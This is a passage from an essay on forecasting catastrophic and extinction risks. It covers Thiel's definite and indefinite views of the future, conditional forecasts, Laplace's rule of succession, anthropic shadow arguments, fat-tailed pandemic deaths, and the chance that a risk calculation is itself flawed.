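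Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a measure that would cut the chance of a certain pandemic by a tenth. The pandemic would kill ten million of its citizens, and the government values each life saved at $10 million, so the loss would be $100 trillion. The measure is worth its cost if

p × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $1 billion

which holds whenever the probability p is above 0.01%. A government that believes these figures and still turns the measure down is acting as if p were lower than that, unless it has a better use for the money. Refusing to name a probability doesn't get it out of the choice.

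The reply is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. The choice shows only whether the government thinks the probability is above or below 0.01%, so the government can make it without a precise forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly would do that if it were based on somebody's guess. A minister can more easily use a hunch to make a decision about a billion dollars than to justify such a ban to the people who would lose by it.

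They also worry about using these guesses in cost-benefit calculations. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify stopping AI development. If one counts all the people who might ever live, almost any probability seems to justify stopping it. This resembles Pascal's argument that a tiny chance of God's existence is reason enough to believe.

In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy takes the opposite view of the same tournament. He needs a figure for future biological catastrophes to weigh the benefits of science against its dangers. He uses the XPT's forecasts because he thinks they are the best that anyone can feasibly produce, and he puts the burden of proof on people who would reject them as the default. Narayanan and Kapoor put that burden on people who would use high forecasts to justify restrictions. Both rules are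 reasonable for their purposes, but neither helps to establish the probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only one direction of error. They give several reasons why forecasts may be too high but leave out possible underestimates because, they say, only high estimates are being used to restrict freedom. They also say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. A reader asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. The question is fair, because their claim requires comparing the probability of catastrophe under two policies, which is at least as hard as estimating it under one.

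They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader agreed, but also wanted the policies to be good enough if the risk is high. Cheap precautions may satisfy the original recommendation without meeting this much harder standard.

Forecasts of how much a policy would change the risk are probably more useful to governments. A forecast may be low because the forecaster expects people to take precautions, and that is no argument for dropping them. Morris therefore proposes asking how likely a disaster is if society adopts a given policy and how likely it is otherwise. These forecasts would be just as hard to check, but they would at least be relevant to the government's decision.

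Some decisions don't depend much on the exact probability. The XPT's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, although superforecasters put the probability of extinction from it at 0.38% and experts put it at 3%. Their agreement applies to small additional sums. It wouldn't extend to halting AI development, which would require an enormous sacrifice and could be justified at one of those probabilities but not the other.

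## Peter Thiel's indefinite thinking applied to catastrophe forecasts

Peter Thiel would probably prefer the $10,000 question to the probability questions, because people answer it by saying what they would do. He might still complain that spreading the money over several dangers is a way to avoid making a plan.

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was an early investor in Facebook, taught a course on startups at Stanford in 2012. A student, Blake Masters, posted notes on each class online, and the notes on class 13, in *Peter Thiel's CS183*, set out Thiel's argument about probability at length. Thiel and Masters later turned the course into a book, *Zero to One* (2014), whose sixth chapter covers the same material. Thiel called views of the future "determinate" or "indeterminate" in the lecture, and "definite" or "indefinite" in the book.

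### Four attitudes to the future

People with a definite view of the future think they can know and control specific things about it, while people with an indefinite view think too much depends on chance for that. Either view can be optimistic or pessimistic, which gives four combinations.

| Attitude | What people expect | What they do | Thiel's example | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite optimism | A better future, and they know how to get there | Carry out big, specific projects | United States until the 1960s | Engineering, art |
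| Indefinite optimism | A better future, but they can't say how | Keep their options open | United States from about 1982 | Finance, law |
| Definite pessimism | A worse future, and they know what it looks like | Save, and copy what works elsewhere | China | Wartime rationing |
| Indefinite pessimism | A worse future, and they have no idea what to do | Protect themselves against losses | Europe, and Japan since the 1990s | Insurance |

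Fisher (2018), in *Summary of ‘Zero to One’, Chapter 6*, gives the same places in the book for the United States, Europe and China.

Thiel finds indefinite optimism the strangest of the four. In 2012, Americans were saving only about 4% of their income, as if they expected to be richer later, while companies hoarded cash because they didn't know what to build with it. He wondered how people could be so optimistic about the future when nobody was working on it. When a founder sells a company, the founder gives the money to a bank, and the bank passes it to professional investors, who buy a bit of everything because nobody involved knows what the money should be for.

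Thiel began the lecture by discussing luck. To find out whether Facebook succeeded by luck, someone would have to start it 1,000 times under identical conditions. Since nobody can do that, he pointed to people such as Steve Jobs and Elon Musk, who built several very valuable companies, as evidence against luck. He called this argument weak and said that no airtight one exists, though Fisher summarises the book as treating such cases as proof that success isn't random.

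Thiel relies on a statistical argument to show that people have some control over the future. If success were all luck, founders who had succeeded once would do no better the next time than anyone else. Mellers and colleagues used the same reasoning to show that superforecasters weren't just lucky.

### Calculus, statistics and life tables

Thiel associates calculus with the definite view and statistics with the indefinite one. Engineers sending a rocket to the Moon calculate where it will be at every moment, and astronomers can work out the positions of the planets decades ahead. A statistician can describe how a thousand startups are likely to do but can't say what will happen to any one of them. Thiel thinks that people who see the whole world statistically stop asking what will happen and only ask how to manage risk.

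He also describes this as process replacing substance. People who don't know what to build concentrate on good procedure, such as assembling a balanced portfolio or a varied CV. In the book extracts in *Thiel on secrets and indefiniteness*, he complains that Americans are more interested in Nate Silver's statistical election forecasts than in anyone's vision of the country 10 or 20 years from now. A forecasting tournament is a good example of such a process, because the organisers can use the same scoring rule and the same kind of team for a question about an Italian prime minister as for one about the end of humanity.

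The contrast between calculus and statistics is too neat, however. The equations for the atmosphere are as deterministic as those for a rocket, but small errors in measuring today's weather grow so quickly that meteorologists give probabilities for next week's. Rocket engineers need statistics too. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some of its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The managers had a definite plan, but the engineers' estimate was much closer to the shuttle program's final record of two losses in 135 flights.

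Thiel comes closest to discussing catastrophe forecasts in his remarks on death. Insurers use life tables, which give the probability of dying at each age. Thiel told the class that a student has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a given year, and a 100-year-old about a 1 in 2 chance. One person in 10,000 reaches 100, and one in ten million reaches 110. These survival figures are consistent with a 50% chance of dying each year after 100, which would leave about one person in a thousand alive after ten years.

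Thiel complains that people who know their odds of dying assume they should "acquiesce to the probabilities". Before life tables, he says, people tried to defeat death. In the 1660s, the chemist Robert Boyle put extending life at the top of a wish list for science. In the 19th century, insurers and statisticians began treating death as a matter of probability. People got better insurance contracts, but Thiel thinks they gave up looking for ways to live much longer.

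The history doesn't support this very well. The people who hoped to defeat death between 1600 and 1850 had little success, and most of the increase in life expectancy came after life tables were in wide use. In Ngo and Nixon's compilation of his statements on progress, Thiel says that the life expectancy of American men rose from 67.1 years in 1970 to 75.6 in 2010, though he was complaining that the rise had slowed. Statistics on deaths also helped to reduce them, since epidemiologists showed that smoking causes lung cancer largely by comparing how often smokers and non-smokers died of it.

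Thiel has a better case if he means the *maximum* length of life. Much of the gain in life expectancy came from fewer people dying young, and hardly anyone reaches 110 even now. But ageing may be very hard to stop, which would explain the lack of progress even if life tables had nothing to do with it.

### From life tables to human extinction

In the lecture, Thiel applied his categories to one global danger, environmental damage. He said that trusting the market to find solutions as it goes along is classic indefinite optimism. People who think the damage is beyond repair are indefinite pessimists. A definite optimist would propose something specific, such as scattering iron filings in the ocean so that plankton absorb more carbon dioxide.

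Thiel did not discuss probabilities of human extinction. Others have borrowed his terms for arguments about AI, but nobody seems to have criticised existential-risk forecasts for being "indefinite". Applying the idea to these forecasts is therefore a reconstruction that Thiel might not accept.

A forecast that humanity has a 3% chance of extinction from AI presents the future as a random draw. That is a reasonable way to think about a large asteroid that nobody can deflect, but the outcome with AI depends heavily on which systems companies build, how carefully they test them and what governments allow. Any forecast has to include a guess about those decisions, and the published number doesn't show what the guess was.

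A forecaster may give a catastrophe a low probability because they expect somebody to fix the problem. Ord assumed substantial efforts against the risks in his estimates, and some of the concerned participants in the 2023 collaboration became less worried when governments and the public began to react to AI. Expecting a response is sensible, and Ehrlich went wrong by leaving it out. But it becomes a problem when everyone expects a response without being able to say who will make it.

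The famines Ehrlich predicted are a good example. Farmers in India and Pakistan planted new wheat developed by Norman Borlaug and other plant breeders, who had started work in Mexico in the 1940s. Someone who told Ehrlich in 1968 that something would turn up would have been right, but only because these breeders had already spent more than twenty years on a specific plan.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that a new technology has a 20% chance of causing extinction if nobody carries out a certain safety plan, and a 2% chance if somebody does. Let *q* be the probability she gives to somebody carrying it out. Her overall forecast is

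*q* × 2% + (1 − *q*) × 20%

| Chance that somebody carries out the plan | Overall forecast of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 16.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 3.8% |
| 100% | 2% |

Two forecasters who agree completely about the technology could publish forecasts of 3.8% and 16.4% because one trusts politicians more than the other. Readers would naturally conclude that one thinks the technology is about four times as dangerous as the other does.

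A forecaster who thinks a plan to prevent extinction is useless might put the risk at 11% with or without it. Another might put the risk at 20% without the plan and 2% with it, give the plan an even chance of happening, and also publish 11%. A government deciding whether to pay for the plan can't tell from the published figure whether the forecaster thinks it would work.

Publishing a forecast can also change how people behave. Suppose a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening without a plan to prevent it and a 2% chance with one. Suppose also that politicians respond to alarming numbers, so the chance that the plan is carried out is five times the published forecast. If the forecaster announces 2%, the plan has only a 10% chance of happening, and the true risk is 18.2%. If she announces 20%, the plan is certain to happen and the risk falls to 2%. Her forecast matches the resulting risk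 only if she announces about 10.5%. Real governments are unlikely to follow such a simple formula, but a reassuring forecast could weaken the effort it depends on.

Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. A company that announces that its rivals will never slow down gives them a reason not to. Thiel hopes the same effect can produce good outcomes. Ngo and Nixon quote him describing the old pictures of cities under the sea and on the Moon as definite ideas that would become self-fulfilling, though nobody has built such cities yet.

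### Publishing both numbers

The simplest remedy is to publish the 20% and the 2% separately, as *conditional forecasts*, which give the probability of an event if something else happens first. Morris proposed them for policies. They show how much depends on human choices. They also stay the same when the plan becomes more or less likely, so publishing them doesn't undermine them in the same way.

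A conditional forecast also forces the forecaster to be definite about who would do what, and by when. "Somebody will sort it out" doesn't work as a condition, because nobody could tell whether it had been met.

The overall figure is still useful to people who have little influence over the outcome. In a war, a general wants to know how each possible plan would turn out, but a family deciding whether to flee wants to know whether the army is likely to win. When it comes to AI, most people are like the family. They can do very little to change what governments decide, so it makes sense for them to treat those decisions as uncertain events.

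Conditional forecasts can mislead people in a different way. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be hard to control. If it is easy to control, there will be no catastrophe. If it is hard, the chance of catastrophe is 30% without the plan and 10% with it. Governments notice warning signs, so they adopt the plan 80% of the time if AI is hard to control and 10% of the time if it is easy. An accurate forecaster would then give these answers:

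With the plan: (0.5 × 0.8 × 10%) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 8.9%

Without the plan: (0.5 × 0.2 × 30%) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 5.5%

The plan cuts the danger by two-thirds whenever there is any, but it seems to make catastrophe more likely because governments mostly adopt it when things look bad. People who see a cancer specialist are likewise more likely than others to die of cancer. To avoid this, whoever writes the question should ask forecasters to imagine that governments drew lots to decide whether to adopt the plan. The answers would then be a 5% chance of catastrophe with the plan and 15% without it.

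### Does indefinite thinking make forecasts too low?

Vagueness about the future doesn't by itself raise or lower a forecast of catastrophe. An indefinite optimist gives a low probability because they expect a solution to turn up, while an indefinite pessimist gives a high one because they expect nobody to cope. So if forecasts are too low for Thiel's reasons, the forecasters' optimism is the cause.

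It is hard to show that the superforecasters were optimists of this kind. The probability they gave for a catastrophe of any kind wasn't especially low, and the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration relied more on the world changing slowly than on anyone preventing a catastrophe. The XPT's participants put a number on the danger from AI but didn't simply accept it, since both groups still wanted to spend money on reducing it.

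Thiel's categories are also fairly loose. In *Definite vs. Indefinite Optimism*, Burgis (2023) calls "your typical Doomer" an indefinite pessimist. But Yudkowsky and Soares make a very specific prediction and want governments to stop the technology, which sounds more like definite pessimism. Readers of *Thiel on secrets and indefiniteness* disagreed about whether biologists who refine their theories are being definite.

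One reader of *Zero to One: A Minimum Viable Review*, a post on LessWrong, thought the real contrast was between self-determination and fatalism. This distinction is useful because whether people can know the future is a separate question from whether they can change it. A doctor may not know which children would catch measles and still vaccinate all of them. Likewise, a forecaster can be very unsure about AI without being fatalistic.

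Definite views can be wrong, as Ehrlich's were. Thiel admires the Reber Plan, a schoolteacher's proposal in the 1940s to build two huge dams across San Francisco Bay and create freshwater lakes behind them. Congress held hearings and army engineers built a scale model, but the plan wouldn't have worked, partly because the lakes would have evaporated too quickly. Thiel also lists Marx among the definite optimists and mentions five-year plans. China's second five-year plan, which began in 1958, became the Great Leap Forward and caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, one of the worst disasters of the century.

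In his Slate Star Codex review of *Zero to One*, Scott Alexander worries that successful planners are just lucky. If a thousand entrepreneurs each have to guess ten yes-or-no questions correctly, about one will get all ten right by chance, and he will be the one everybody hears about. Alexander doubts that this explains Musk, who has succeeded several times. He also calculates that someone with a 90% chance of getting each step right will complete a ten-step plan 35% of the time, compared with less than 3% for someone with a 70% chance.

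His arithmetic applies to the safety plan as well. The 2% figure assumed that somebody carries it out. If the plan has ten steps and the people in charge have a 90% chance at each, then simply deciding to attempt it reduces the risk to

0.35 × 2% + 0.65 × 20% ≈ 13.7%

With a 70% chance at each step, the risk stays at about 19.5%. Anyone with a definite plan therefore still needs a well-calibrated estimate of how likely it is to work.

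Thiel's defenders can reply that people achieve more if they don't dwell on the odds. *Zero to One: A Minimum Viable Review* imagines a society where anyone who tosses 10 to 20 heads in a row achieves something great. More people try if they believe they can do it, so the society gets more successes than it would if everyone knew the odds. That may work well for startups, because most failures cost the founders and investors some money and everyone else very little. But it is a bad way to plan for humanity's safety, since a government that is sure its plan will work has no reason to prepare a second one.

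Critics of low forecasts get more help from Thiel's view that people have stopped believing in *secrets*, meaning important truths that someone could discover but that few people know. A forecaster who doesn't believe in secrets will expect AI companies to move along a path that everyone can see. *MIRI Conversations*, a summary of a 2021 debate about the speed of AI progress, reports that Yudkowsky called the AI researcher Paul Christiano's view "perfectly anti-Thielian" for this reason. Christiano doubted Yudkowsky's prediction that one project would pull far ahead, because he thought that when many people are trying to build something, a slightly worse version nearly always comes first.

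The debate at least produced some estimates of how often technological trends jump. Researchers at AI Impacts had looked at 38 trends and found large, well-documented jumps in ten, but they had deliberately searched for trends that might contain jumps. One reader tried to correct for this and arrived at a rate of 24%. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, thought the figure for AI might be as low as 5%. A jump need not cause extinction, but a superforecaster who accepts Shah's 5% and keeps her extinction forecast of 0.38% must believe that no more than about one jump in 13 would do so. With the reader's 24%, it would be no more than about one in 63.

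### Thiel and the fear of Armageddon

Thiel was once an ally of people who worry about extinction, as might be expected of someone who dislikes complacency about the future. According to *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, he was an early funder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares now leads, and spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit in 2013. He also wrote an essay on markets and the apocalypse in 2008.

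More recently, Thiel has worried about what frightened people might do. The notes to his February 2024 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (Conversations with Tyler, 2024) mention an existential risk that he thinks people overlook and his belief that muddling through leads to disaster. That belief fits his older complaint about indefinite optimism. After another interview that August, a commenter on *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* thought Thiel was increasingly sympathetic to people who fear AI, but expected humanity to shut AI down before it could win.

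Thiel fears a tyrannical world government. *EA as Antichrist* summarises his argument, which he frames around the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy. He expects such a figure to promise peace and safety and to create a stagnant global state. Fear of Armageddon, whether from nuclear war or AI, would help persuade people to accept it. He has suggested that the Antichrist would probably seem a great humanitarian, perhaps even an effective altruist. In 2025 he made a similar case to the journalist Ross Douthat. In *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, Woodhouse understood him to mean that the people and forces opposing technological progress *are* the Antichrist.

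None of this implies that extinction is unlikely. If the commenter understood him correctly, Thiel expects humanity to survive AI because people will stop it, so his view depends on the kind of response that forecasts tend to leave unstated. But anyone who quotes his attack on indefinite thinking to support higher forecasts should add that he considers the alarm itself dangerous.

His worry makes sense without the theology. Suppose that extinction and permanent tyranny are equally bad, and that there is no risk of tyranny without the safety plan. If the plan cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 2%, but has a 10% chance of producing a permanent tyranny if humanity survives, the total chance of a terrible outcome is 2% + 0.1 × 98%, or 11.8%, which is still better than 20%. If the chance of tyranny is 25%, the total rises to 26.5%, and the plan does more harm than good. The XPT's extinction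 questions don't measure this risk, because a world government that kept everyone alive would count as a success. Thiel's argument against the plan depends on how likely such a government is, and he doesn't seem to have said how likely he thinks it is.

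## What humanity's survival so far says about the risk

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and humans have survived for roughly 300,000 years. People who expect the world to carry on unchanged often rely on records like these. How much an unbroken record proves is partly a mathematical question, and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the best-known answer more than two centuries ago.

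### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose an event has some fixed but unknown chance *p* of happening each year. Before looking at the record, someone thinks every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so after *n* quiet years the high values of *p* look much less plausible. Averaging *p* with these new weights gives the chance that the event happens next year:

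∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's *rule of succession* for an event that has not happened yet. Ord presented it in a seminar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as a simple way to set a starting probability for unprecedented events.

The years from 1946 to 2025 make 80 full years without nuclear weapons used in war, so the rule gives 1/82, or about 1.2%, for the next year. To get the chance of reaching the end of 2100 without any use, one multiplies the chances of 75 more quiet years. Each quiet year makes the following one look slightly safer, and nearly everything cancels:

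81/82 × 82/83 × … × 155/156 = 81/156 ≈ 52%

That leaves about a 48% chance of at least one use by 2100. The same calculation for 300,000 years of human survival gives a 300,001/300,076 chance of surviving the same 75 years, or a 0.025% chance of extinction.

| Record | Event | Chance next year | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years without nuclear use in war | At least one use | 1.2% | 48% |
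| 300,000 years of human survival | Extinction | 0.0003% | 0.025% |
| 80 years of human survival alongside nuclear weapons | Extinction | 1.2% | 48% |

The first two rows are both outside views, and the first is far from reassuring. But it covers a much milder event, since one small nuclear bomb on a battlefield would count. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 4% chance that nuclear war would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. That is consistent with the first row's 48% if the first use of a nuclear weapon had about a one-in-twelve chance of leading to deaths on that scale.

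The third row shows a problem with the rule, because nuclear use and human extinction can't both have a 48% chance unless every use leads to extinction. The rule gives the same answer for both because it assumes we know equally little about each. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that, with no years of data, the rule puts the chance of nuclear war in the first year at 50%, which is clearly too high. The post proposes choosing a more sensible starting chance, for example from how often all-out wars have begun between the two most powerful countries. One way to do this is to replace the 2 in 1/(*n* + 2) with one divided by the starting chance.

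| Starting chance per year | Chance of nuclear use next year | Chance of nuclear use by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% | 48% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 46% |
| 1% | 0.56% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 6.5% |

The starting chance still matters a great deal after 80 years of survival, but hardly at all after 300,000 years. With the longer record, a starting chance of 1% still gives a 0.025% chance of extinction by 2100.

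The rule's result also depends on the unit of time. After one quiet year, counting in years gives a one-in-three chance of the event in the next year, while counting in days gives almost one in two. Sevilla and Erdil correct for this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. For an event with no past cases, their version gives 75/(80 + 75), or 48.4%, so the choice of unit makes little difference to the nuclear figure.

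A more common mistake is to compound the 1.2% as if the yearly chance were known, which gives 60% by 2100 instead of 48%. The 1.2% is an average over many possible rates, and the true rate may be one of the low ones. If the yearly chance were equally likely to be 0% or 2.4%, the average would still be 1.2%, but the chance of at least one use in 75 years would be only 42%. A commenter on *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* suspects that many long-range estimates are too high because people projected them from yearly ones.

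Laplace knew his rule was meant for people who know only the record. He used it to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, then added that anyone who understood why it rises should be far more confident. People have a lot of other evidence about nuclear war too, including the Cuban missile crisis and dozens of false alarms and other incidents that might have led to one. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combined the historical record with the views of experts and forecasters, and got a 1.1% yearly chance of nuclear war, including 0.38% for a war between the United States and Russia. The total is close to the 1.2% from Laplace's rule, but the two estimates aren't independent, since both use the same decades without a nuclear war.

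### A limit on natural extinction

The long record is much more informative about dangers that have been around for all of it. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided choosing a starting probability. They asked instead which rates of extinction would make humanity's survival an extraordinary fluke. If the yearly rate is μ, the chance of surviving *t* years is

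e^(−μt)

They took *t* to be 200,000 years, a cautious estimate of the age of *Homo sapiens*. If the extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. Counting from the appearance of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000.

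These limits cover every natural danger, including those that nobody has discovered. They are also consistent with fossil studies, which suggest that typical mammals suffer no more than about two extinctions per million species a year. Mass extinctions are rarer still, with 18 known from the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years on average. The XPT's forecast of a 0.004% chance of extinction from non-human causes by 2100 is equivalent to roughly 1 in 2 million a year, comfortably below even the tightest limit.

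The calculation assumes that the danger has stayed the same or declined, so it provides little evidence about dangers that people created recently. The same formula, applied to eighty years of survival with nuclear weapons, makes only yearly extinction rates above 2.9% look unlikely. Powerful AI has existed for far less time, so survival so far is even weaker evidence about its risk.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably much larger. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If only one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the lower of those odds implies a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction in 1962, more than four times the loosest natural limit. Kennedy was guessing and the one in a thousand is an assumption, so the calculation doesn't establish that the danger exceeded the limit,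 only that it would take little to exceed it.

Humanity's past survival record still provides a little evidence about natural dangers that modern life makes worse. Someone who claims that a naturally occurring disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that travel, crowding and other modern conditions have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous as the loosest limit from that record allows, and 870 times as dangerous as the tightest limit allows.

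### The anthropic shadow

Any argument from humanity's survival may be biased. If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to study the record, so anyone who studies it will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the world is. This is an *observation selection effect*, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that such effects make natural catastrophes look rarer than they are.

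To apply their example to a thousand planets, suppose each has a 50% chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption in a given million years, and that such an eruption kills all intelligent life nine times in ten. Then 500 planets have no eruption, 450 lose their intelligent life, and 50 have an eruption that some of it survives. Of the 550 planets that still have intelligent life, only 50, or 1 in 11, have had an eruption. Scientists surveying these planets would estimate the chance of an eruption at about 9%, which is too low by a factor of 5.5.

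The factor grows as the catastrophe gets deadlier. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical frequencies deserve no confidence. On these grounds, they criticise two physicists' well-known argument that particle colliders are safe because the Earth and Moon have survived over four billion years of natural cosmic rays with more energy than any collider can produce. Physicists would find their own planet intact even if such collisions often destroyed planets.

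We would observe that humanity had survived however high the risk was, so Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, use Earth's formation date to estimate the risk instead. If something frequently wiped out planets, most surviving scientists would live on planets that formed early, before it had much time to strike. Earth formed rather late, so they infer that such catastrophes strike a given planet no more than about once in a billion years.

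Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested how much the effect could change their own limits. They supposed that humans had needed some lucky step, such as the invention of language, before anyone could study the past. This loosened the limits by less than a factor of two, however unlikely the step was. That is because if extinction were very common, most of the few species that developed science would have done so quickly and would have a short history, whereas humans have a long one. The record becomes uninformative only if science had to take almost 200,000 years. They find this implausible because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

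The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks that no correction is needed. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he accepts that survivors on dangerous planets will usually find fewer eruptions than they should have expected. But he argues that surviving for a long time is evidence that one's planet isn't dangerous, and that the two effects cancel out.

Suppose there are 10,000 dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption in each period is 50%, and 10,000 calm ones, where it is 1 in 11. On both, each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. After eleven periods, about 14 dangerous planets and 3,900 calm ones still have inhabitants. Suppose a scientist on one of these surviving planets finds exactly one eruption in its past. About 5 of the surviving dangerous planets have that history, and so do about 386 of the calm ones. She should therefore put the odds at about 72 to 1 that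 she lives on a calm planet, where the true rate matches the rate she found. The 10% chance of surviving an eruption doesn't affect these odds, because it reduces both counts by the same factor.

Thomas compares this with research on diet. If a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat Mediterranean food, the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack is no evidence about the diet. If the researcher had instead picked ten people at random when they were young, and all of them had reached 100, that would be impressive. Ćirković and colleagues treat humanity like the first group, but Thomas thinks the second may be the better comparison. He also imagines a Martian watching Earth, whose own existence doesn't depend on what happens here. The Martian can learn about the risk from Earth's long survival, and humans have the same evidence.

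Thomas's argument depends on a disputed view about probability. Some philosophers think that learning which person you are can be evidence about how many people exist, which would complicate the reasoning when a catastrophe changes that number. Still, his central point looks right. The 5.5 describes what survivors on a planet with a known danger tend to find, but a scientist trying to estimate the danger has to allow for how few dangerous planets still have scientists. *Against Anthropic Shadow* independently concludes that the uncorrected estimate is probably fine, though its author worried that so many clever people disagreed.

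For nuclear war the dispute hardly matters, because any survivors of a past war would have recorded it. Ćirković and colleagues' formula for the distortion is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, where P is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. If a nuclear war had a 50% chance of happening in the past 80 years and a 99% chance of leaving survivors, the record would understate the risk by about half of one per cent.

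### Fat tails

Past records can also mislead because the worst events are rare but cause most of the deaths. Suppose 99 epidemics in 100 kill 10,000 people each, and the other one kills 100 million. The average is about a million deaths per epidemic. A record of 50 epidemics has a 61% chance of including none of the largest kind, in which case its average is 10,000, a hundred times too low. If the record does include one, its average is at least two million, which is too high. The average of past losses is therefore usually an underestimate, even though it would be right on average across many such records.

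Statisticians call a quantity *fat-tailed* when rare extreme cases dominate its total in this way. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb argue that pandemic deaths are fat-tailed, and that they know of almost nothing else as erratic except deaths in war and certain business losses. (Nassim Taleb is a former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, a book about rare events.) One of their tests measures how much of the total comes from the largest case. The tallest person's share of a group's total height soon becomes negligible as more people are added, but the largest pandemic in their record keeps a substantial share of the deaths as more pandemics are added. They conclude that nobody should compare pandemics with car accidents or falls from ladders, whose death tolls never grow a thousandfold from one year to the next.

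Their model is a *power law*, in which the chance that an epidemic kills more than *x* people is

(L/x)^α

where L is the smallest number of deaths that counts and α, the tail exponent, measures how quickly large epidemics become rare. They estimate that α is below 1. If it were 0.5, epidemics ten times as large would be only about three times as rare, so each step up in size would add more to the expected deaths than the step before. With no upper limit, the average would be infinite. The number of people alive sets a limit, of course, but then the average depends mostly on the few epidemics that come near it.

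Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, adds that an epidemic's growth rate can be well behaved even when its death toll isn't. A disease that has killed 100 people will have killed about 30,000 after 60 days if the toll grows by 10% a day, and about 440,000 if it grows by 15%. A forecaster who is off by five percentage points on growth could therefore be off by a factor of 14 on deaths.

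It is still uncertain how fat the tail is. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a power law may fit them, but that distributions without a fat tail in the strict sense fit equally well. Under those distributions, the average death toll is finite even without a limit on deaths. His reanalysis shows that 72 cases are too few to determine whether the tail is fat.

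*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), which Taleb co-wrote early in the Covid pandemic, concludes that single-number forecasts of fat-tailed variables are unscientific, even when they look reasonable. Forecasters who defend single probabilities, including Tetlock, have a good reply. A pandemic either will or won't kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the probability that one will can't be infinite, even if there may be no useful single-number forecast of how many people the next pandemic will kill.

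A power law even gives such probabilities. The table shows the chance that an epidemic that kills at least a million people goes on to kill 800 million, and the chance that at least one does so if three such epidemics strike by 2100.

| Tail exponent α | One epidemic | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 1.5 | 0.004% | 0.01% |

The superforecasters' 1.8% for a pandemic catastrophe is consistent with this model, but a modest change in α, well within the range that the data on 72 epidemics allow, would raise or lower the estimate a lot. The defenders are right that a single probability makes sense, though past losses don't determine it very well, as Taleb argues. A forecaster who works from the average pandemic, or from the worst one she remembers, will tend to estimate too low a probability.

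### When the calculation might be wrong

Some risk estimates rely on scientific calculations instead of historical records, and these estimates can be very small. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist at an Oxford conference put the chance that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster at less than 1 in 10⁴⁰.

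Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should adopt a number like that as it stands. It is the probability of disaster *if the argument is sound*. The overall probability also includes the chance that the argument is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report calculates a one-in-a-billion risk. It looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. She also thinks disaster is unlikely even if it is flawed, and gives that one in a thousand as well. Then

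(1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the report. A more precise calculation wouldn't help, because the risk would still be about one in a million even if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

The chance that the report is wrong may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though lives depend on it. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

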